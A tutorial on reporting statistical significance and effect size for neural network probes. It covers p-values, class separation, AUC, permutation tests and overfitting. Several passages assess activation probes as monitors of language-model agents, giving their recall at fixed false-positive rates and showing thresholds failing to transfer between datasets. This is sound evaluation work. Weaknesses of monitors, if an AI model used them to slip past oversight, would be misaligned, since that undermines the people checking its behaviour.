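# Reporting Statistical Significance and Effect Size in Neural Network Probing

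## What a probe measures and the two questions its result answers

A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. In a language model, every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own list at every layer. These lists are often thousands of numbers long and aren't designed for people to read. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a sentence is true. If the probe predicts the property well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about that property.

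A probe's score is evidence about whether the activations carry any information about the property and, if so, how much. The score alone often doesn't answer both questions. Suppose a probe gets 51 percent of 40,000 yes-or-no items right. Random guessing would almost never do that well, but the probe is still wrong about nearly half of the items.

Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2022) traces probing to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Within a year or so, other groups had applied the idea to sentence embeddings and the hidden states of a translation network, and Alain and Bengio had proposed it for image models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) links linear probes to older work in neuroscience that trains linear classifiers on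 fMRI scans to decode what a brain represents at a given moment. Early probing papers tended to take a good score at face value. Belinkov's review collects the doubts that followed, beginning with whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low.

### Reading truth from one layer

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Their simplest task uses 1,594 sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, from a dataset that Marks and Tegmark (2023) compiled in *The Geometry of Truth*. The main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer.

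1. Run every sentence through the model and store the 4,096 numbers at the final token, the full stop. By that position the model has had the chance to gather information from the whole sentence.
2. Split the sentences at random into 1,116 for training and 478 for testing.
3. Subtract the average training activation from each list, giving h. Then search for 4,096 weights w, one per activation, such that p(true) = σ(w · h) comes out high for true training sentences and low for false ones. Here w · h is the weighted sum of the activations, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
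4. Freeze the weights, apply them to the 478 test sentences, and compare the outputs with the correct labels.

The test sentences are necessary because a perfect training score is not evidence of anything. With 4,096 weights and only 1,116 training sentences, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of its training set, even a random one.

Poulis and colleagues score their probes by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a random true sentence a higher output than a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. From layer 4 onwards, the probe for simple city sentences is nearly perfect, which is clearly not luck even without a significance test. When scores are weak, we have to ask separately whether the probe beats chance and by how much.

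### Is there an effect, and how large is it?

Accuracy is easier to reason about than AUC, so suppose a probe had labelled 263 of the 478 test sentences correctly, or 55 percent.

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that there is no effect. Here, it means that the activations contain no information the probe can use, so each label is a coin toss and the expected accuracy is 50 percent. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Here, that is the probability of 263 or more correct labels out of 478, which is about 0.016.

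The *standard error* is the typical amount by which a score would vary if someone repeated the experiment. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, defines it in roughly this way. For a probe that guesses at random between two equally likely answers on 478 fresh sentences, it is 2.3 percentage points, so the observed score lies 2.2 standard errors above chance. A report should also state what counts as a repeat. In *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), a probing study of a small Gemma model, the error band shows how much scores vary across five ways of dividing the same prompts into training and test sets, which is different from how much they would vary across new test sentences.

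An *effect size* is a measure of magnitude whose expected value does not grow with the number of test items. Accuracy and the margin over chance, here 5 points, are both effect sizes. A *confidence interval* puts a range around the effect size. The 95 percent interval for this probe runs from about 50.5 to 59.4 percent. True accuracies in that range are reasonably compatible with the data, and those outside it are much less so. The procedure captures the true value in 95 of 100 valid studies on average, but this does not mean that this particular interval has a 95 percent probability of containing it. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that readers make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests, but that many still overstate how certain the interval is to contain the true value.

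Three invented results, with the same calculations applied to each, show how loosely the p-value follows the accuracy.

| Correct labels | Accuracy | Standard errors above chance | p-value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 1.9 | 0.055 | 49–94% |
| 263 of 478 | 55% | 2.2 | 0.016 | 50.5–59.4% |
| 26,300 of 47,800 | 55% | 22 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 54.6–55.5% |

The most accurate probe has the largest p-value. The lower two rows have the same accuracy, but the p-value is far smaller in the row with a hundred times as many sentences, because its standard error is a tenth as large. The American Statistical Association warns in *The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) that any effect, "no matter how tiny, can produce a small p-value" if the sample is large enough or the measurement precise enough, and that large effects may produce unimpressive p-values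 in small samples.

Poulis and colleagues tested a layer-25 probe on equations with three arithmetic operations, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", using a prompt that asks the model whether the equation is correct. The probe reached an AUC of 0.59. With 300 test equations, random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, with a standard error of about 0.033. The probe's score is therefore about 2.7 standard errors above chance, which most journals would accept as significant. But given one true and one false equation, the probe still ranks them in the wrong order about four times in ten.

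A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't be the probability that a finding is false. Reading p = 0.016 as a 1.6 percent chance that the finding is false is a second common mistake. How often significant findings are false depends on how many of the tested effects are real. Suppose a researcher probes 1,000 places in a network, of which 100 carry the property, and her test detects 80 percent of those. With a threshold of 0.05, she gets 80 real hits and 45 false ones. Thirty-six percent of her significant findings are then false, although all of them have p-values below 0.05.

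Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests every assumption behind its calculation, not just the null hypothesis. The figure of 0.016 assumes that the 478 sentences are independent, but sentences about cities in the same country may not be. It also assumes that nobody picked this layer because its score looked good. If either assumption fails, the p-value can be tiny even when there is no effect.

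### Two meanings of "separation"

Researchers often use "separated" to describe both the distance a probe finds between true and false sentences and the distance between the probe's result and chance.

One is the distance of a score from its null distribution, the spread of scores that the same procedure gives when the effect is absent. This distance, z, is the observed score minus the null mean, divided by the null's standard deviation. It measures evidence for the effect and appears in the table's "standard errors above chance" column.

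The other is the distance between two classes of items. A probe's weighted sum places each sentence at a point on a line, so the true sentences form one distribution and the false sentences another. Class separation, d, is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation of individual sentences within a class. If both distributions are normal and equally wide, an accuracy of 55 percent corresponds to a d of only about 0.25, and the two distributions would look like one on a plot.

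Yet with 47,800 test sentences, that same probe has a z of 22. The z is measured in standard deviations of the probe's score under the null, not of individual sentences. The score's standard deviation shrinks as the test set grows, so if there is any effect at all, z keeps rising as sentences are added. The spread of individual sentences depends on the activations and the data, and collecting more sentences does not change it. Writing that "true and false sentences separate by 22 standard deviations" would therefore badly mislead readers, who would picture two distributions with a wide gap between them.

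Probing makes this mistake easy. Activations cost one pass through the model, and templates produce labelled sentences by the thousand; the largest true/false dataset that Marks and Tegmark use has 31,960 rows. A study that treats every token as an item gets there faster still. (Not every study is large. The Gemma study used 85 prompts, and with so few the greater danger is missing a real effect.)

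Researchers can also train probes at many places in a network. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a separate truth probe for every attention head in every layer. Many of the probes did no better than chance, and the best reached 83.3 percent on validation data. If a researcher tests 35 depths at a threshold of 0.05 and there is nothing to find at any of them, the chance of getting at least one "significant" depth is 83 percent, assuming the depths are independent. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real rate is lower, but still far above 5 percent. Picking the best of many scores also inflates that score, so the search distorts the answers to both questions.

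### Present, computed, used

Even a tiny p-value and high accuracy don't settle how to interpret a probe's result. People cite probing results as evidence for three increasingly strong claims: that the information is present in the activations, that the network computed it, and that the network uses it.

A held-out score above chance supports the claim that the information is present, though that information may concern something that only correlates with the label. Poulis and colleagues applied their near-perfect probes from layers 4 to 10 to negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The AUC fell to about 0, which means the probes still separated true sentences from false ones almost perfectly but ranked them in reverse, as a probe for truth would not. The problem disappears in the middle layers. On the original sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 would easily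 have passed any significance test, and their effect size was close to its maximum.

A high score is also a poor guide to how prominent a property is in a model's activations. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that probes on a speech model recover the speaker's identity with 94.5 percent balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) and the speech sound with 70.3 percent. The higher score for speaker identity doesn't mean that it shapes the activations more than the speech sound does.

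A probe can find information that the model didn't compute, because the information was already in the input. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, prove that a language model's contextual embeddings contain no more information about a word-level grammatical task than the sentence itself does. Processing can rearrange information about the sentence but can't add to it. Hewitt, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, gives the example of a classifier trained to recognise objects in a camera's pictures. The classifier's success doesn't show that the camera learned to recognise objects.

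Probing is still useful despite the theorem, because a linear probe tests whether a weighted sum is enough to read the property off, not just whether the property is present. A network can transform its input substantially to make that possible. But the probe also learns from labels, so its success may come from its own training rather than the network's. Hewitt's testable version of the claim therefore requires the probe to do better on the network's representation than on a baseline, such as the representation from a network with random weights. Both questions then apply to the improvement over the baseline, which can be nonzero beyond serious doubt and still too small to matter.

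People who want to monitor or steer a model usually care about whether the model uses the information a probe finds, and no probe score can establish that. As Belinkov points out, researchers train the probe separately from the model, and the model's output plays no part in the probe's score. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes.

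Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, probed the activations of an object-counting image model for the count. They also copied activations from one image's run into another's to see whether the model's answer changed. In the final layers, probes on the image patches containing objects predicted the count with over 90 percent accuracy, but swapping those patches' activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes on the same kind of patch did poorly, but swapping could change the answer. Choosing layers by probe accuracy would therefore have missed the ones where these activations affected the answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where a language model had just answered wrongly, a probe on its final layer recovered the right answer 73.9 percent of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

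Probes do sometimes find information that a model uses. Belinkov cites work by Giulianelli and colleagues (2018), who used a probe to adjust a language model's activations and improved its handling of subject–verb agreement. But a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe found. Marks and Tegmark fitted one truth probe to the cities data with logistic regression and another by taking the difference between the average true and average false activations. The probes were about equally accurate on a separate set of statements about Spanish vocabulary. They then pushed the activations of false vocabulary statements along each probe's direction and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change in the model's verdict and 1 means that the model treats false statements as true with the same confidence as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic regression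 direction scored 0.13 and the difference-in-means direction 0.77.

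## Theory: how strong evidence can accompany weak decoding

If we know how a linear probe's scores (its weighted sums) are distributed within each class, we can calculate how accurately a threshold will classify the items and how small a p-value a given number of items will produce.

### From class separation to the other measures

Suppose a researcher applies a probe with fixed weights to n new items from each of two classes, such as true and false sentences. Suppose also that the scores within each class are normally distributed, with the same standard deviation in both, and that we choose units in which this standard deviation is 1. If the false sentences have a mean score of 0 and the true ones have a mean score of d, then d is the class separation. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) ≈ 0.84.

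The average of n independent scores has variance 1/n. The difference between the two class averages therefore has variance 2/n and standard error √(2/n), and dividing d by that standard error gives

t = d / √(2/n) = d · √(n/2).

This is the statistic of an ordinary two-sample t-test. With hundreds of items or more, it nearly equals the number of standard errors between the observed difference and zero.

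For the AUC, draw one true and one false sentence at random. The difference between their scores has mean d and variance 2, because the two variances add. The true sentence wins whenever the difference is positive, so

AUC = Φ(d/√2).

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) inverts this formula to convert the AUCs of harmful-request probes into separations.

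Accuracy needs a threshold. The best one lies at d/2, halfway between the means, where the two bell curves cross. Franz and von Luxburg (2014), in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy*, prove that no other rule based on the score does better when the classes are equally common and equally spread. Each class has a probability of Φ(d/2) of landing on the correct side, so

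best accuracy = Φ(d/2).

*Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues, 2020) gives an approximation for the reverse calculation near chance, d ≈ 5 × (accuracy − 0.5), so each percentage point above 50 adds about 0.05 to d.

Each class mean lies d/2 from the overall mean. The difference between the classes thus contributes d²/4 to the variance of the scores, on top of the 1 that comes from variation within classes. The share of variance that the class explains is

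R² = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4) = d²/(d² + 4).

Mutual information is the amount by which a score reduces uncertainty about the label. When two classes are equally common, learning an item's label outright is worth 1 bit, or 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Guo, Shamai and Verdú, in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, consider a signal X that arrives as √snr · X plus normal noise with variance 1, where snr is the signal-to-noise ratio. When snr is small, the information is half of snr times the variance of X, whatever the shape of X's distribution. If we code the two labels as −1 and +1, X has variance 1 and the classes lie 2√snr apart. Setting that distance equal to d gives snr = d²/4 and

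information ≈ d²/8 nats, for small d.

With d = 0.1 and 10,000 items per class, t = 0.1 × √5,000 = 7.1, and the two-sided p-value is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹². The AUC is 0.528, and the best accuracy is 52.0 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The class explains 0.25 percent of the variance in the scores, and a score provides about 0.002 bits of the 1 bit needed to know an item's label.

Only the formula for t contains n, so only t grows as items are added. The table gives t for two sample sizes.

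| d | Best accuracy | AUC | Variance explained | Bits | t, 100 per class | t, 10,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50.4% | 0.506 | 0.01% | 0.00007 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 52.0% | 0.528 | 0.25% | 0.002 | 0.7 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 0.638 | 5.9% | 0.04 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 1 | 69.1% | 0.760 | 20% | 0.16 | 7.1 | 71 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 0.921 | 50% | 0.49 | 14 | 141 |

A d of 1 with 100 items per class has the same t as a d of 0.1 with 10,000. Two papers could therefore report practically the same p-value, one for a probe that is right 69 percent of the time and the other for a probe that is right 52 percent of the time. (For the larger separations, the bits come from an exact formula that Guo and colleagues give for two equally likely signals. At d = 2 the approximation d²/8 would give 0.72 bits, which is much too high.)

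Meyen and colleagues use birth weights as an example. Newborn girls weigh a little less than boys, with a d of about 0.25, so the best guess of a baby's sex from its weight is right only about 55 percent of the time. Yet with 3,000 babies of each sex, the formula gives a t of 9.7, which is strong evidence that the average weights differ.

The strength of the evidence also depends on which statistic the researcher tests. Marking each item as right or wrong discards the distance between its score and the threshold. In the running example, 52.0 percent of 20,000 items is 5.6 standard errors above chance, while the difference in means is 7.1 standard errors above zero. When d is small, a test of accuracy needs about 1.6 (π/2) times as many items to match the t-test. It needs even more if the researcher must also learn the weights from the same data. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016)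 calculate in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* that a test which trains a linear classifier on half the data and checks its accuracy on the other half needs at least 6.3 times the sample of a direct test for a difference in means. A test of accuracy can therefore miss a difference that another test would detect easily.

All of this takes n to be the number of independent items. Suppose instead that the 20,000 sentences come from 20 templates with 1,000 sentences each, and that the separation varies between templates with a standard deviation of q. Meyen and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for experiments in which each of N people completes K trials:

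t ≈ d · √(N / (q² + 4/K)).

The t statistic falls from 7.1 to 2.7 when templates take the place of people and q = 0.15, the value assumed for human participants. Even unlimited sentences from the same 20 templates would raise t only to 3.0. Average accuracy stays at about 52 percent.

### Matched pairs and single items

Many probing datasets consist of matched pairs, such as a true sentence and a copy with one word changed to make it false. The two sentences share a topic, a length and most of their words, so their probe scores tend to be similar.

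Suppose each pair has its own base level along the probe's direction, and these levels have a standard deviation of 1 across pairs. Each sentence adds its own noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true version scores 0.3 higher on average. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the base level, so the difference has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2 = 0.14. The true sentence therefore scores higher in Φ(2.12), or 98 percent, of pairs.

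For a single sentence, the variation shared within a pair does not cancel, so the standard deviation within each class is √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, and d is about 0.30. The best single threshold classifies 56 percent of sentences correctly. Comparing a true and a false sentence from different pairs identifies the true one only 58 percent of the time.

Significance depends just as heavily on whether the test uses the pairing. With only ten pairs of typical data, a paired test gives a t of about 6.7, while a test that ignores the pairing gives about 0.7.

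The 98 percent figure applies to a user who has both versions and must pick one. A monitor that reads one sentence at a time would get 56 percent. An effect size in standard deviations is therefore ambiguous unless the author specifies which standard deviation. Here, dividing 0.3 by the spread of the differences gives 2.1, while dividing it by the spread of single sentences gives 0.3. In the lie-detection data that Franz and von Luxburg reanalysed, d was 0.27 across participants and 0.03 across single trials.

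A probe with access to more activations can sometimes cancel the base level itself. Suppose another activation carries the same base level, with its own noise of 0.1, but doesn't respond to truth. Subtracting it from the original score gives a d of 2.1, and one threshold then classifies 86 percent of single sentences correctly. A weak result along one direction therefore doesn't prove that every linear probe would do badly.

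### Rare positives

A detector with an AUC of 0.90 may not be useful, because the highest-scoring negatives can trigger false alarms. *Recall* is the share of positives that the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of negatives that it flags.

Under the assumptions above, an AUC of 0.90 corresponds to d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.81, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Flagging only 1 percent of negatives requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. That threshold is also about half a standard deviation above the mean of the positives, so the detector flags only Φ(1.81 − 2.33), or about 30 percent, of the positives.

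If only one item in 1,000 is positive, then 100,000 items include 100 positives, of which the detector catches 30, and 99,900 negatives, of which it flags 999. The *precision*, the share of flagged items that are positive, is about 3 percent. The AUC is still 0.90 because it compares one positive with one negative, regardless of how common each is.

Something similar happens with single neurons. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf et al., 2023) looks for the concept that best matches each neuron of an image classifier, as measured by AUC. One neuron in ResNet18 separates recreational vehicles, trailer trucks and garbage trucks from all other images with an AUC of 0.96. Those vehicles make up 0.3 percent of the images. If the neuron's activations were normally distributed with equal variance for the vehicles and the other images, a threshold with a 1 percent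 false-positive rate would find 56 percent of the vehicles, and six out of seven flagged images would show something else.

Measured recall can also be disappointing. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) evaluates monitors for language-model agents. On one test set, a monitor that combines activations with observable features reached an AUC of 0.957. It caught 64 percent of the positives at a threshold chosen to keep the false-positive rate within 5 percent, and 74 percent when the limit was 10 percent. The study had required 80 percent at both limits.

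How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports low recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate on all but one of its datasets, but argues that a false-positive rate of 20 to 40 percent could be reasonable if the probe only flags cases internally and isn't the sole layer of monitoring. At those rates, the hypothetical detector with an AUC of 0.90 would catch 83 to 94 percent of positives.

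A threshold chosen on one dataset can also be wrong for another. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in one test suite, then applied them to toxic prompts from another. There they caught between 19 and 34 percent, depending on the model. AUC can't be used to detect this problem, because shifting every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Many classes

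With two equally common classes, a perfect probe scores only twice chance. With 1,000 equally common classes, chance is 0.1 percent, so a probe with 5 percent accuracy scores 50 times chance but is still wrong 95 percent of the time. On 10,000 test items, guessing would produce about 10 correct answers and this probe about 500, which is 155 standard errors above chance.

In a real example, Bykov and colleagues compared methods for naming neurons on the 1,000 output neurons of ResNet18, each of which stands for a known class of image. An older method, Network Dissection, named 19.2 percent of them correctly. That is about 190 times the accuracy of random guessing among the classes, yet the method was wrong about four neurons in five. The researchers' own method named 73.2 percent correctly.

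Accuracy can also hide large differences between many-class probes. One probe might always narrow 1,000 classes down to 20 candidates, including the right one, and then pick among the 20 at random. It would be right 5 percent of the time, but its shortlist would supply log₂(1,000/20) = 5.6 of the 10 bits needed to identify the class. Another probe might also be right 5 percent of the time but spread its errors evenly over the other 999 classes, so that its answers supply only about 0.2 bits. Counting how often the right class appears among a probe's top 20 choices would distinguish the two.

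### Separation created by fitting

So far we have assumed that the researcher fixed the weights before seeing the items. If she scores the probe on the same items she used to fit it, the probe can appear to separate classes that don't differ.

Suppose each class has 1,000 items, and each item has 4,096 independent activations that are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. In each activation, the two class averages differ slightly by chance, and the variance of that difference is 2/1,000 = 0.002. Over 4,096 activations the squared differences add up to about 8.2, so the distance between the class averages is √8.2 ≈ 2.9. The mean-difference direction runs from one class average to the other. Single items still have a standard deviation of about 1 along this direction, because their deviations from their class average are independent of where the averages fall. On the fitting data, d is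 therefore about 2.9, the AUC about 0.98 and the best accuracy about 92 percent. On new data the direction has no relation to the labels, and the probe performs at chance.

For p independent activations, the accidental separation is

d ≈ √(2p/n).

Putting this into the formula for t makes n cancel, leaving t ≈ √p. With 4,096 activations, a naive t-test on the fitting data gives a falsely significant t of about 64 no matter how many items the researcher collects, although more items do shrink the false separation.

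Rosenblatt and colleagues point out that a probe with enough activations to fit any labelling can reach 100 percent accuracy on the fitting data for the real labels and for every random shuffling of them, so this accuracy can't be used to distinguish a real effect from none.

Experiments with meaningless labels confirm that held-out data solves the problem. *To See or To Please*, a 2026 study of vision-language models, trained probes on 1,000 samples with random labels and scored them on held-out folds. Average balanced accuracy was between 0.478 and 0.486 in the three models, and no layer exceeded 0.53. On the same activations, probes that predicted whether the model had received the image reached at least 0.99. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) made a similar comparison for directions in image models. Directions built from the real group labels gave a held-out separation of 1.10, while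 those built from shuffled labels gave 0.03.

Held-out scores can understate how well a linear probe could do, however, because noise in the training data pulls the probe away from the best direction. Suppose the 4,096 activations do contain a true separation of D = 1, enough for 69 percent accuracy along the best direction. With 1,000 training items per class, the mean-difference probe's separation is about √(D² + 2p/n) = 3.0 on the fitting data but only about D²/√(D² + 2p/n) = 0.33 on new data, where its accuracy is 57 percent. This held-out figure is a fair measure of the probe after this much training, but it is well below what a better-trained linear probe could reach.

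### Correlated activations and unequal spread

Real activations are correlated, and this changes the figures. For accidental separation along the mean-difference direction, the relevant number of dimensions is roughly the *participation ratio*, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) uses to count how many directions a representation occupies. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal axes of the activations, then

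participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The effective dimension of the activations equals the full width when every axis has the same variance, and 1 when all the variance lies along one axis. Suppose it is 100 in a layer of 4,096 activations. With 1,000 items per class, a difference-of-means probe fitted to pure noise then has a d of about 0.45 and an AUC of about 0.62 on the fitting data. That AUC is much lower than the 0.98 expected if all 4,096 axes had equal variance, but the naive t is still about 10. A low effective dimension doesn't limit overfitting in the same way for logistic regression, which can put large weights on axes with little variance.

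Correlation also affects how real signals combine. One of the simulations by Rosenblatt and colleagues shifts each of 23 independent dimensions by a quarter of a standard deviation, so any one of them alone would classify 55 percent of items correctly. For independent dimensions the squared separations add, so the best weighted sum has a d of 0.25 × √23 = 1.2 and an accuracy of 73 percent. If every pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.3 within each class, d would be only 0.43 and accuracy 59 percent, because the dimensions would share much of their noise. Correlation can also help, as it did when the probe used an activation that tracked only the base level to subtract that level.

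Unequal spread does most damage to predictions about the tails. If the two classes have standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, the AUC becomes

AUC = Φ(difference in means / √(σ₀² + σ₁²)).

When positives and negatives differ in spread, the same AUC can go with very different recall. At an AUC of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, recall is 61 percent if the positives are twice as spread out as the negatives, and 4 percent if they are half as spread out. The 30 percent calculated earlier applies only when the spreads are equal. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, an activation monitor tested on 762 unfamiliar requests had an AUC of 0.942 and a false-positive rate of 1.8 percent. The equal-spread formula predicts a recall of 55 percent, but its actual recall was 71 percent. Researchers should therefore measure recall directly and use the formula only for rough planning.

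Classes can even differ in spread alone. If both have the same mean but one has three times the standard deviation of the other, the AUC is exactly 0.5. A rule with two thresholds that assigns extreme scores to the wider class would still be right 74 percent of the time. Reporting only the AUC would miss this difference in spread.

Probes that assign each item to the class with the nearer average have a related weakness. According to *Optimal properties of centroid-based classifiers for very high-dimensional data* (2010), differences in scale between the classes can seriously mislead them. When both classes have the same number of training items, the estimated average of the more variable class contains more noise. In high dimensions, this noise puts that average further from every new item, so the classifier favours the less variable class.

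### What each measure is good for

Accuracy is the easiest measure to understand, and it works well when the classes are about equally common and both kinds of error are about equally serious. If only one item in 1,000 is positive, a classifier that labels every item negative is 99.9 percent accurate, so accuracy is nearly meaningless in that case. Balanced accuracy fixes this problem but still depends on the classification threshold.

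AUC is better for comparing probes across datasets because it requires no threshold and doesn't depend on how common the positives are. Bykov and colleagues also note that it is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney statistic, a standard test for whether one group tends to score higher than another, so the same calculation can give a p-value. Its main drawback is that it compresses differences near the top of the scale. At an AUC of 0.90, losing a tenth of the class separation lowers the AUC only to 0.876. When Tsatsos moved a probe from a Llama model to a successor trained from it, the probe kept about 88 percent of the separation achieved by a newly trained probe, with an AUC of 0.897 compared with 0.930 for the new one.

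For a monitor, recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the measure closest to what users will experience. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) argues for it in high-stakes uses, where false alarms are a serious problem. It can also reveal failures that are less visible in AUC. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) finds that recall at a 10 percent false-positive rate ranks its probes in the same order as AUC but with larger gaps between them. On one safety dataset, recall was 82 percent for a probe trained on the model it monitored and 55 percent for one carried over from other models without calibration. However, the measure is noisy. With 300 negative test items, the threshold for a 1 percent false-positive rate depends on about three of them.

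R² is most natural for a quantity, such as a count or a date. For a yes-or-no label, it depends heavily on how common the positives are. *General formulae for transforming Pearson’s r to the scale of Cohen’s d* (Metsämuuronen, 2026) gives the general conversion, from which R² = d²/(d² + 1/(p(1 − p))), where p is the share of items that are positive. A correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a d of 0.52 with equal classes and 1.18 with a 95-to-5 split. A detector with an AUC of 0.90 explains 45 percent of the variance when the classes are equal, but only 0.3 percent when one item in 1,000 is positive. An effect with a low R² can still be important. Metsämuuronen cites research on aspirin in which a correlation of about 0.03, less than a tenth of a percent of the variance, corresponded to thousands of deaths prevented.

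Bits are useful for comparing tasks with different numbers of classes if the report also includes the number of bits a perfect answer would need. They are harder to estimate than accuracy because they depend on the probabilities a probe assigns as well as on its top choice. Small amounts of information from independent readings of the same label roughly add, so even a weak probe can be useful. If 1,000 tokens in a document shared a label and each gave an independent score with a d of 0.1, their average would have a d of 3.2 and classify 94 percent of documents correctly. Tokens from one document usually share much of their noise, so the real gain would be smaller.

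## Theory and simulation: testing whether a probe beats chance

So far we have used formulas to work out how far a score strays from chance by luck. They assume independent items, fixed weights and a single test, and real studies seldom meet all three conditions. In a permutation test, the researcher instead repeats the same analysis many times on shuffled labels to see how high the probe scores when the labels have nothing to do with the activations.

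### The permutation test

Suppose a researcher scores a truth probe by cross-validation. She divides her sentences into five groups (folds), trains a probe on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been the test set. She then runs a permutation test as follows.

1. Choose a score, such as the average AUC over the folds, and compute it with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the sentences. If several items share a label because they come from the same prompt, move their labels together.
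3. Rerun every step that used the labels, including any tuning or choice of layer, and refit the probe.
4. Record the new score, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B null scores.
5. Count the null scores that are at least as high as the real one, call the count b, and compute

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

If the null hypothesis is true, the real labelling is one more random labelling, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. This is why the formula adds 1 to both counts. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the formula and gives the conditions under which it is exact. Many programs compute b/B instead, which can give a p-value of zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) calculates that this understates p by about 1/B. The error matters most when a researcher corrects for many tests, because a p-value of zero stays at zero after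 any correction.

With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), or about 0.005 for 200 shuffles. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured how well a single direction in the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, separates true sentences from false ones. The AUC was 0.938 on 45 pairs of well-known facts, 0.792 on 250 pairs of more obscure ones, and 0.638 on 250 pairs from a mixture of two datasets. All three results have p = 0.005 because none of the 200 shuffles matched the real score on any dataset. These p-values therefore can't be used to rank the results by strength of evidence, let alone by effect size.

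More shuffles lower the floor on the p-value and make its estimate more precise. If the true p-value is 0.05, the estimate's standard error is 0.015 with 200 shuffles and 0.002 with 10,000. A researcher can also use a normal curve to convert the real score's distance from the null into a p-value, but far below the floor the result depends on the curve's assumed shape.

### Which labels to shuffle

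Refitting the probe thousands of times is slow, so researchers often shuffle fewer labels, but this changes the hypothesis under test.

The fastest shortcut is to freeze the trained probe and shuffle only the test labels. The null hypothesis is then that this probe's outputs are unrelated to the labels of new items. For the probe that labelled 263 of 478 sentences correctly, this gives nearly the same p-value as the coin-toss calculation. The test is valid if the test items are independent and were not used to train or choose the probe. It can't detect a leak between the training and test data, because it counts leaked answers the same way as other correct predictions.

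Another option is to shuffle only the training labels, refit the probe and score it on the real test labels. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) does this to check that its linear probe isn't so flexible that it can fit any target. But a probe trained on shuffled labels has a more or less arbitrary direction, which can still separate the real classes well if they differ along the directions in which the activations vary most. The null scores may then spread far above and below 50 percent because the activations contain the class information.

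Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found a wide null of this kind. Yen changed a year in each of a set of biographies, then asked a language model to split them into separate claims and correct any errors. The model sometimes restored the original year and sometimes copied the altered one. A probe trained on a different dataset, in which a text contradicts what the model has memorized, separated 108 restored years from 62 copied ones with an AUC of 0.98 at the last layer. A test that shuffled the claims' labels gave the smallest p-value possible with 2,000 shuffles. But when Yen scored random directions on the same claims, 95 percent of them had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91.

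The shuffled labels show that the probe's scores are related to the years. The random directions test whether training on contradictions found anything that an arbitrary direction would not. After correction for 21 layers, only the last layer passed that test, and only under two of the three ways in which Yen drew the random directions. (Comparing a probe with one trained on an untrained network raises a different question again.)

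### What counts as an independent item

If we record the layer-10 activations of R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, at every token while it answers 50 exam questions, we get more than 10,000 activation vectors. Under ordinary five-fold cross-validation, a logistic regression can identify which of the 50 responses a token came from more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for guessing. Neighbouring tokens in a response have very similar activations, so a held-out token differs little from its neighbours in the training set.

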